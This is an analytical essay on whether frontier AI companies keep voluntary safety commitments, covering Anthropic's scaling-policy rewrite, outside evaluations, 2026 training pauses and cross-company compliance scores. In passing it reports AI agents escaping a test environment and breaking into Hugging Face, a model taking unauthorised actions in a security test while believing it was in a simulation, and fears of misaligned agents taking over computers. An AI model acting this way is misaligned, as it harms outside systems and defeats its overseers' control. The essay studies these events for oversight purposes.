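Many people outside Anthropic felt that the company had broken its word. One critic recalled asking employees, on more than a dozen occasions, about an older, vaguer assurance that Anthropic wouldn't speed up AI progress. The employees answered that the RSP, by contrast, was an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to, and compared it to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. Another critic said many people had relied on the pledge, for example when making career decisions.

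Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he argues that the policy always allowed for changes, including if competitors weren't making similar promises. In its original 2023 proposal, METR also suggested that a company might keep going if the danger from less careful rivals was too great. Karnofsky had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom, or who had relied on it, though he guessed there was some truth in the complaints.

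The 2023 escape clause was much narrower than this defence implies. According to Williams and Freund, it let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. Ordinary competition would hardly meet that condition, but it could trigger the second version, from October 2024, which applied whenever another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to act.

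So people who relied on the pledge in its first year had good reason to think it would hold even if rivals were careless. Anthropic itself, not just an employee, had called the commitment unilateral. People who joined or invested later could have read the wider clause, but it was in a footnote, and the company still described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards.

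A defender of the policy told critics that he had only explained when the text required a pause, and had never said the text wouldn't change. One critic answered that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. That goes too far. The change took a year of effort and damaged Anthropic's reputation, and a promise that is this hard to withdraw does restrain a company to some degree, though not enough in this case to make Anthropic accept a long pause.

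### GovAI's second thoughts

Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to view it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options if it couldn't build the required safeguards: pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and then use the escape clause, or drop the pledge openly and offer something else. They preferred the third because the second would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little to the danger, even if that was false. They also valued the Risk Reports, since no other frontier company explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

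They still had several objections. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards used to mean publicly breaking a pledge, and admitting high risk in a report won't cause the same outcry. Other companies had copied Anthropic's policy and might now copy the retreat without the new reports. Anthropic could also have promised more that was within its own power, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. It would also judge its own work in most cases. Mowshowitz was more sceptical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought the new policy rested mainly on trust because the company could change its contents whenever it liked.

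The first results are mixed. Anthropic has met several of its Roadmap goals, including one ahead of schedule. It gave itself until January 2027 to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), after comparing the two on its biological weapons classifiers. The August Risk Report disclosed the contractor problem and raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude of the company's reasoning about that risk. These disclosures support Karnofsky's claim that honesty would be easier once bad news no longer led to a pause.

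METR was less convinced by one part of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that this threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress, and that Anthropic didn't think its newest released model had met it.

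This matters for the pledge because the new threshold is based on the higher of the two old ones. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously defined that older threshold by the same test, two years of progress in one year. The company has since adjusted the wording twice, so the match isn't exact. But under the old policy, a finding like the one in November would probably have required either security against state-backed hackers or a pause. Anthropic had withdrawn the pledge less than nine months before that finding.

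Since then, Amodei (2026) has argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry needs to slow down. Karnofsky doubted that a policy like Anthropic's would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. In November 2026, however, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

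### The Trust's new powers

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since the rewrite. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic now also writes that, in situations the policy doesn't cover, it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. That is a statement of intention, and an outsider could never show that the company hadn't considered pausing.

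The most significant change expanded the role of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since version 3.2, also in April, the Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief it regularly. The Trust already had a stronger power under version 3.0, since both it and the board must approve the report if Anthropic wants to proceed with a risky model mainly because rivals are just as dangerous.

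The board must consult the Trust on changes to the policy, but the Trust can't veto them. It can still influence the board, because it elects four of the seven directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of those four seats was vacant as of October 2026, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, so he could have had the deciding vote in a dispute even though the Trust was entitled to elect a majority.

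The Trust's position may weaken after Anthropic's stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company through a special share, and that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. But if enough founders leave, control passes to the trustees. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive in 2023 but could not keep him out, so the Trust's formal powers might not matter much if most of the staff opposed it.

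At least one amendment has reduced oversight. Version 3.0 entitled all staff with ordinary clearance to read the full Risk Reports. Since July, Anthropic has had to show the full text to only 200 employees, and the rest get a version with a few passages removed, so fewer people can notice if a public report leaves out something important. Anthropic says it made the change because it is growing and some of the material is very sensitive.

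### Both promises as they looked in 2023

A forecaster reading the first RSP in September 2023 could have asked whether Anthropic would have the ASL-3 safeguards working in its public products when it first released a model that needed them, and whether the pledge to pause would still be in force three years later. Anthropic did have the safeguards working in time, but it withdrew the pledge within those three years.

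| Model | ASL-3 safeguards ready | Mark | Pause pledge still in force | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One actor | Yes, because safeguards cost less than holding back a flagship model | Right, on thin evidence | No, because a pause becomes too expensive as rivals catch up | Right |
| Routines | Yes, because the policy has an officer and a condition for release | Right, on thin evidence | Yes, because rules tend to carry over | Wrong |
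| Factions | Unclear | No prediction | Unclear | No prediction |

The unitary-actor model does best, but its first forecast was less certain than it now seems. Nobody knew in 2023 what building the safeguards would take, and Anthropic had warned that it might require breakthroughs. The model's second forecast was safer. In an undated comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a reader thought it unlikely that the company would pause until its safety measures were good enough, and Williams and Freund also doubted it before Anthropic rewrote the policy.

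The model works here whether Anthropic wanted money or a safe outcome for the world, so withdrawing the pledge reveals little about its motives.

The routines model correctly predicted that Anthropic would build the safeguards, because the policy tied them to a release and put an official in charge. The process was new, and new processes often start badly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, for example, was late. But Anthropic had twenty months to prepare, and the release couldn't properly go ahead without the safeguards. The model was wrong about the pledge in the same way it was wrong about OpenAI's requirements. Organisations tend to keep their rules, but less reliably when a rule is about to require a major sacrifice.

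The factional model makes no prediction because in 2023 outsiders could see no division over the policy. Anyone using it would probably have expected safety-minded staff to defend the pledge against the commercial side. But the person who did most to remove the pledge worked on safety and had helped invent such policies. Job titles would have been a poor guide to his position, as Krasner's criticism of Allison suggests.

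With inside information, the model might have predicted well by early 2025. Karnofsky made the RSP his main work, while most of the people whose help it needed had other priorities. That would give him very high salience in the bargaining formula. He also reported to the official who, with the chief executive, proposes changes to the policy. But the campaign became public only once it had succeeded, so a forecaster outside the company couldn't have used any of this.

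### Whether cost is enough to explain the difference

The simplest explanation of the two outcomes is that Anthropic could bear the burden of building the safeguards but not of pausing. Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", while Karnofsky thought the next level might require a pause of several years. The same official was in charge of both promises, which supports this explanation, because Anthropic should have kept both if having someone responsible were enough.

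But cost doesn't explain why the company failed at something cheap. Running the classifiers on the contractors' conversations would have cost little compared with running them for the public, and nobody seems to have decided against it. Four parts of the policy, taken together, suggest that both things matter:

| Promise | Likely cost | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on public products | Moderate | Built into releases, with regular oversight | Kept |
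| Protection for contractors' conversations | Low | A setting bypassed the checks | Missed |
| Security against sophisticated insiders | High | The same officer, but no agreed meaning | Revised away |
| Pausing if safeguards fall behind | Very high | The same officer, but ASL-4 never defined | Revised away |

The ratings are rough, and whoever assigns them already knows which promises were kept. Still, the pattern is reasonable. Neither of the promises that demanded a lot of Anthropic lasted. Of the less demanding ones, it kept one with the help of a procedure and missed an even easier one because it had no procedure for it.

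The two promises that required large sacrifices were also the vague ones, so the table can't separate the effect of sacrifice from the effect of vagueness. Karnofsky offers a third possibility, that goals work when they are ambitious but achievable. He thinks the pledge failed because nobody could see how to meet the conditions for avoiding a pause. This partly restates the sacrifice explanation, since Anthropic could always have kept the pledge by pausing but wasn't willing to, and no officer or checklist could have made pausing a small sacrifice.

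A better test would be a clear promise that would require a sacrifice to keep and that has a good procedure behind it. The Roadmap doesn't yet provide one. Anthropic chose the Roadmap's goals partly by asking the people involved whether they were doable, and none of the goals completed so far required the company to hold back a model.

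## Staff protest and delayed models in 2026

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, Karnofsky said publicly that he did not believe any frontier AI company would, on its own, slow AI development significantly because of a policy like the RSP. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both interrupted some of their training, and Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Whether his forecast was wrong depends on whether six weeks counts as significant and on what caused the delay.

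### A letter that the chief executive signed

Anthropic's leaders publicly asked for a way to slow down before their staff did. On 4 June the company became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face.

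A week later, employees of several frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signers, who numbered 1,324 according to Willison (2026), included Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours.

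In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless their board gave in. The signers of the 2026 letter made no threats and addressed the government instead of their employers, which makes the letter hard to use as evidence for the factional model. If staff and the chief executive want the same thing, they have little to bargain over, although the letter may have helped both against colleagues who wanted faster releases.

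OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause followed two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic, the model still believed it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the internet.

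The incidents came first and seem to have prompted both the letter and the pauses, although some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic each had their own accident to explain, so either might have paused to investigate even without the letter.

The incidents also weakened the prisoner's dilemma that had made pausing look irrational, because a company that went ahead now risked another break-in that would hurt the company itself. Two close rivals therefore paused within weeks of each other, apparently without an agreement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

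### Coxon's resignation

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure the researchers worked under, though he didn't claim it was fake. The researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

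Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Marks attributed the companies' behaviour to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

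These statements gave outsiders unusually good evidence of what senior safety staff believed, but much weaker evidence that those staff could force a change. One researcher had left, and neither Hubinger nor Marks threatened to follow. Amodei also warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, so he and Marks largely agree on this point.

On Saturday 12 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Days before Coxon resigned, Anthropic had written that it would say more "in the coming weeks" about slowing down. The company was therefore already planning some kind of announcement, though the resignation may have affected the essay's timing or tone.

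In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up drastically since the summer. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on attacks nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

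He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to its employees', companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone and which required it to give up relatively little. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf objected that the man proposing the rules ran the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

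### What the evaluators found

Amodei admitted that outsiders had reason to want more than Anthropic's own reports, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). METR soon found an example of such a choice.

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but not enough to double the pace, which would have crossed its threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but that overall it could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

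The public version left out how uncertain Anthropic was about being below its own threshold, which matters more than the trivial difference between 1.97 and 2. Karnofsky had hoped that honesty would become easier once bad news no longer led to a pause. Bad news would not have led to a pause in this case, but the public report was still more reassuring than the private one. Anthropic did give METR the private version and let it publish the discrepancy, which counts in favour of his view.

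METR could compare the two because it had worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free access to its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

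METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, based on a combined index of test scores, gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

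Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could state its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions.

In September, Anthropic had promised evaluators the right to publish their findings without its editorial control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). It seems to have kept that promise in a narrow sense, since METR published conclusions that embarrassed it. But when an evaluator can publish its conclusions without most of the evidence, readers have to trust the evaluator much as they had to trust the company, although the evaluator has less reason to mislead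 them.

The terms were still better than before. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a lighter METR review done under an older arrangement. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the whole review, though it didn't.

### What Anthropic delayed

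On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters that day to demand a ban on AI systems that build better successors, and Coxon spoke to them.

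Eleven days later, Amodei published his second essay and announced several kinds of delay. Some coverage merged them. Johnson's, for example, treats the six weeks as a delay to a release. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei applies the six weeks to pretraining.

- *Pretraining.* Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. It might wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.
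- *General releases.* It paused the release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse, and pushed back some launches.
- *Use by its own staff.* It limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- *Use in research.* After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. This is an experiment.

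*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants a much longer waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models. If a company trained four such models a year, Anthropic's version would apply for 56 days of the year and the longer one for 240 to 360. The company would do nearly all its research with its newest model under the shorter period, but most of it with an older model under the longer one.

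Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was also moving more than 100 others there, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These transfers may matter more than the delay, because researchers who permanently leave model development can't make up the lost time there in February.

How much of this outsiders can check varies a good deal:

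| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | METR's analysis, with most of the key evidence redacted |
| The models Anthropic had in July posed a low catastrophic risk | Anthropic's report, and METR agreed |
| Anthropic paused some training in the summer | The company's word |
| It delayed pretraining from November to January | The company's word |
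| It paused general releases | The company's word, since outsiders don't know the planned dates |
| It is moving more than 100 staff to safety work | The company's word |

METR finished its assessment on 29 October, so it doesn't cover a delay that began in November. A reader on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that somebody would expose it if it were false. That is a fair argument against an outright lie, but employees might see nothing to expose if the delay merely coincided with a quiet period in the schedule.

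Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside Anthropic and could settle the matter. They have access like that of employees, so they could presumably see when the run was first due to start. In January they could also report whether security had improved. But by Amodei's wording, the delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied. The company's Roadmap can be more exact. Its goal on finding jailbreaks, due in January 2027 and met in October, required a comparison with outsiders.

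### The forecast from 24 February

On the day of the rewrite, a forecaster could have asked whether Anthropic would, by the end of November, delay training or releasing a frontier model for safety reasons and to its own disadvantage. If we accept the company's account, it did.

| Forecaster | Forecast on 24 February 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| One actor | No, because rivals were close and Anthropic had just dropped a pledge for that reason | Wrong |
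| Routines | No, because nothing in its usual practice suggested a pause, and the rule demanding one was gone | Wrong |
| Factions | Unclear | No prediction |
| Karnofsky | No company slows significantly by itself because of such a policy | Right, but on a narrower question |

The factional model makes no prediction because outsiders knew of only one campaign inside Anthropic over the policy, and Karnofsky had just won it. He wanted to remove an obligation to pause, which is weak evidence of whether the same people would choose to pause later.

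The unitary-actor model would have done much better in September. By then the incidents had given the companies more reason to stop, and both had shown that they would stop for a few weeks. The routines model would also have done much better, because Anthropic had recently paused. But a forecaster in February could not have known that the company's own AI models would break into outside systems.

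The routines model also comes closer to predicting what happened with releases than with training. Anthropic had already made its releases depend on the classifiers, so delaying a launch because they aren't good enough is roughly what the procedure was meant to do. A forecaster who expected the classifiers to fall behind could have predicted that delay, although nothing public in February suggested that they would.

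### Whether six weeks is significant

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a company that makes no progress for six weeks gives up nearly half its lead. Measured as a share of that lead, a six-week delay is some evidence against Karnofsky's forecast.

The delay looks smaller when measured against Anthropic's own progress. If METR's central estimate is right and the company is moving at twice its earlier pace, it could stop completely for six weeks of every year and still make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. Its yearly progress would be 1.77 times what it was before. It also isn't stopping completely, since it can keep improving existing models and researching new methods while pretraining is delayed.

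The six-week delay is also far shorter than the pause Karnofsky worried about in February, when he thought the old policy might force one lasting years. A forecaster could reasonably call the delay significant for the race but not for the overall speed of AI development. Karnofsky didn't specify a length, so we can't score his forecast on this point without choosing one for him.

The second half of his forecast is easier to judge. Nothing in the current RSP seems to have required the delay to pretraining. The policy obliges Anthropic to wait if it has a highly capable model and it is clear that no competitor will soon have one, but Amodei's description of the race rules that out. He wrote that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard for the next generation, which sounds like a new judgement by its leaders. The policy is more likely to have caused the paused releases,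 because of the classifiers, but Amodei did not say how long that pause would be.

Karnofsky was right about what he predicted, but anyone who took him to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down at all would have been wrong, and that is the mistake that would have mattered to a regulator. In November, the old policy would probably have required Anthropic either to have security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers or to pause. Under the new policy, it chose a short pause to work on security. The outcomes are similar, except that Anthropic could now decide how long to pause.

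### What the delay cost

Anthropic's shares rose on the day of Amodei's essay, although investors were expected to punish a company that held back for safety. Nolan reported that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. They closed up 15.9%, at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

One day's trading is poor evidence of why investors bought the shares, which had been on the market for less than two weeks. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown, but they may have attracted buyers. Still, the price doesn't support the claim that shareholders would abandon a frontier company over a delay of this size.

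It also casts some doubt on whether Anthropic acted "at its own cost". Postponed launches bring in no revenue, and the staff it moved were building products or models that it could have sold. But if customers and investors reward a reputation for caution, Anthropic recovers part of that cost. Amodei counts on such rewards. When recruits join because of a safety practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

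In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) only partly accepts Anthropic's claim that it has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its choices dictated by circumstances in ways that outsiders can't easily see. The events of 2026 include possible examples of all three.

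### Why Anthropic waited

Of the explanations, security has the longest history. Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before the staff letter and the summer's disclosures. Also in April, it revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Such a model is worth stealing, and its theft would also wipe out the lead Anthropic had paid for, so the company has reason to protect the weights whether it cares about money or the mission. Security fits the reason Amodei gave for waiting, but it doesn't explain the 14-day rule, which does not prevent theft.

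The incidents explain the summer pause better than the autumn one. In the summer, Anthropic stopped training in response to specific failures, but Amodei wrote that the November decision did not follow any incident or credible concern about one. The incidents probably still influenced that decision indirectly, since he named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace.

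By November a stricter law also looked more likely. Voters' anger about AI had helped shape the midterm elections, and the House Democratic leader had promised to make regulation a priority for the party's new majority. Amodei used the essay to propose legislation and presented the company's delays as first steps toward following it voluntarily. A company that expects a rule loses less by adopting it early, and gains some credibility when it argues about the details. The same reasoning had already applied to the embedded evaluators. According to Amodei, the White House has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

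Anthropic's lobbying complicates this account. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would have overridden some state laws and let evaluators work without a licence (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Six weeks later, Amodei called for testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. He also argued that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

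The chief executive and the people who drafted the bill may have wanted different things, which would fit the factional model. It is equally possible that Anthropic acted as one, starting with a modest offer and improving it after a public backlash. The leak doesn't show who inside the company argued for what. But a forecaster who relied only on Amodei's essays, or only on the draft bill, would have been misled about what Anthropic would support.

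Staff pressure is the hardest influence to measure. Anthropic's leaders had started moving engineers to security in April, had asked for a way to pause in June and, before Coxon left, had promised to say more about slowing down, so a staff revolt is unlikely to have forced the delay. Employees could have influenced the decision less directly, because Anthropic recruits people who care about safety and losing them would hurt the company. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the months before the delay, and the new jobs in alignment and security might persuade others to stay.

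That possibility can't count as evidence for the factional model here, because the incidents, the likely new laws and the need for better security were all pushing Anthropic in the same direction as its staff. A clearer test would be if those pressures eased, say because Congress rejected regulation and a rival took the lead, and Anthropic's researchers still wanted to wait while its leaders didn't.

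## What compliance scores across companies show

Most of the cases so far became well known because something went wrong, so they probably make broken promises, and fights over them inside the companies, look more common than they are. Several research groups have avoided this problem by checking many companies against the same list.

### Sixteen companies, eight commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. Wang and colleagues used the commitments' own wording to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no checks. The commitment on public reporting became seven checks, such as whether the company reports its model's limitations and its safety evaluations.

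Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and check, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company passed a check only if the researchers found a public document showing that it had done what it promised.

On average, the companies passed 53% of the checks. OpenAI did best, with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

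The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The seven original signers averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. But six of those seven are the Forum's members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, so signing early probably made little difference by itself.

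The scores also vary a lot between commitments:

| Commitment | Average, all 16 companies | Average, six Forum members |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar labels | 92% | 100% |
| Public reports on models | 64% | 81% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 83% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 67% |
| Helping with society's problems | 35% | 50% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 75% |
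| Protecting model weights | 23% | 44% |

The figure for watermarks is misleadingly high because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and most of those companies passed automatically. The figure for weights is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give 17% in their summary and 23% in their table, apparently because they score Palantir 0% in one place and 100% in the other.

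Compliance can vary just as much within a single commitment. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations, although both belong in the same document. A company weighing its interests would behave this way, since listing a model's abilities helps sell it. Routines could also explain it, because companies already published product descriptions before they made any promise.

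### Whether the company or the promise matters more

If a company-wide goal or a strong leader determines how a company treats its promises, some companies should do well on nearly all of them and others badly. A company should instead keep some promises and neglect others if compliance depends on whether a promise has an owner and a procedure, or on how burdensome it is. Readers can compare the two patterns using the published table.

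The average of all the scores in the table is 49%. (It differs from the 53% above because it counts each commitment equally, however many checks it has.) OpenAI, for example, averages 85%, which is 36 points higher, while the average for red-teaming is 35%, which is 14 points lower. If only these two differences mattered, OpenAI would score 49 + 36 − 14 = 71% on red-teaming. It scored 100%, and the extra 29 points are specific to this pairing of company and commitment.

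Repeating this for all 128 scores, then squaring the three parts and adding each up, shows how much of the variation comes from each source:

| Scores included | Company | Promise | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 34% | 35% |
| Without watermarks | 41% | 17% | 41% |
| Six Forum members only | 10% | 42% | 48% |

Across all sixteen companies, compliance scores vary about as much by company as by commitment, with a standard deviation of 20 points for the companies' averages and 21 for the commitments' averages. When the watermarking commitment is excluded, scores vary more by company. Giving Palantir 0% for weight security would change the shares in the first row by about five points at most.

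Among the Forum's members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, differences between companies account for only 10% of the variation in scores. If the scores were random, the figure for six companies would be about 11%, so this is no evidence that the companies really differ. Leaving out watermarks as well raises the share only to 14%, compared with 31% for differences between promises.

Knowing which company made a commitment therefore helps a good deal in predicting compliance when comparing OpenAI with Apple, but very little when comparing OpenAI with Google. Even the gap between OpenAI and Apple may have little to do with goals or leaders. Wang and colleagues point out that a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly doesn't develop models.

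Either routines or costs could explain the result for the leading companies, and the scores can't be used to distinguish between them. A company may have a better procedure for publishing reports than for protecting model weights, but protecting weights is also more expensive.

Neither pattern separates the effect of factions from other causes. A powerful safety team might raise its company's score on every promise, which would look like a company-wide goal. Or it might fight only for the promises it cares about, which would affect the pairings, but so would differences between businesses, luck and scoring mistakes. One of the 30 checks comes close to measuring a faction's power. To pass it, a company must empower its trust and safety team, for example by giving it enough resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed. Since Inflection did badly overall, and OpenAI and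 Anthropic did well without passing, the check doesn't help predict compliance. The most likely reason is that companies publish too little about who has power inside them.

A researcher can't detect factions from a single set of scores, because that would require scores from before and after a change in personnel, with costs and procedures staying the same.

### Scores over time

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes out twice a year, so it at least allows comparisons over time. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

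| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Alibaba Cloud (0.87) and Mistral (0.33) appear only in the newer of these two editions. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

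A forecast in July 2025 that each company's score would stay the same would have been off by an average of 0.24 points. A forecast that gave every company the 2025 average would have been off by 0.72. This supports the rule that tomorrow will resemble today, although the scores may be stable partly because the expert panel has changed little.

The large fall in xAI's grade could have several causes. The leader of its safety team and nearly all its founders left between the two editions, which seems to support the factions explanation. But xAI also stopped answering the institute's survey, the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. Any of these three could have lowered the grade even without those departures.

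Anthropic's score barely moved, although in between it withdrew its pledge to pause. One reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But safety frameworks are only one of the index's six areas, and the index covers more than promises. It also gives credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe.

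The companies' average scores vary about twice as much as the averages for the six areas, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.4. Among the top three companies, the area averages vary more than the company averages, with standard deviations of about 0.5 and 0.3. That matches the White House scores, though the areas may differ only because experts grade some more harshly than others.

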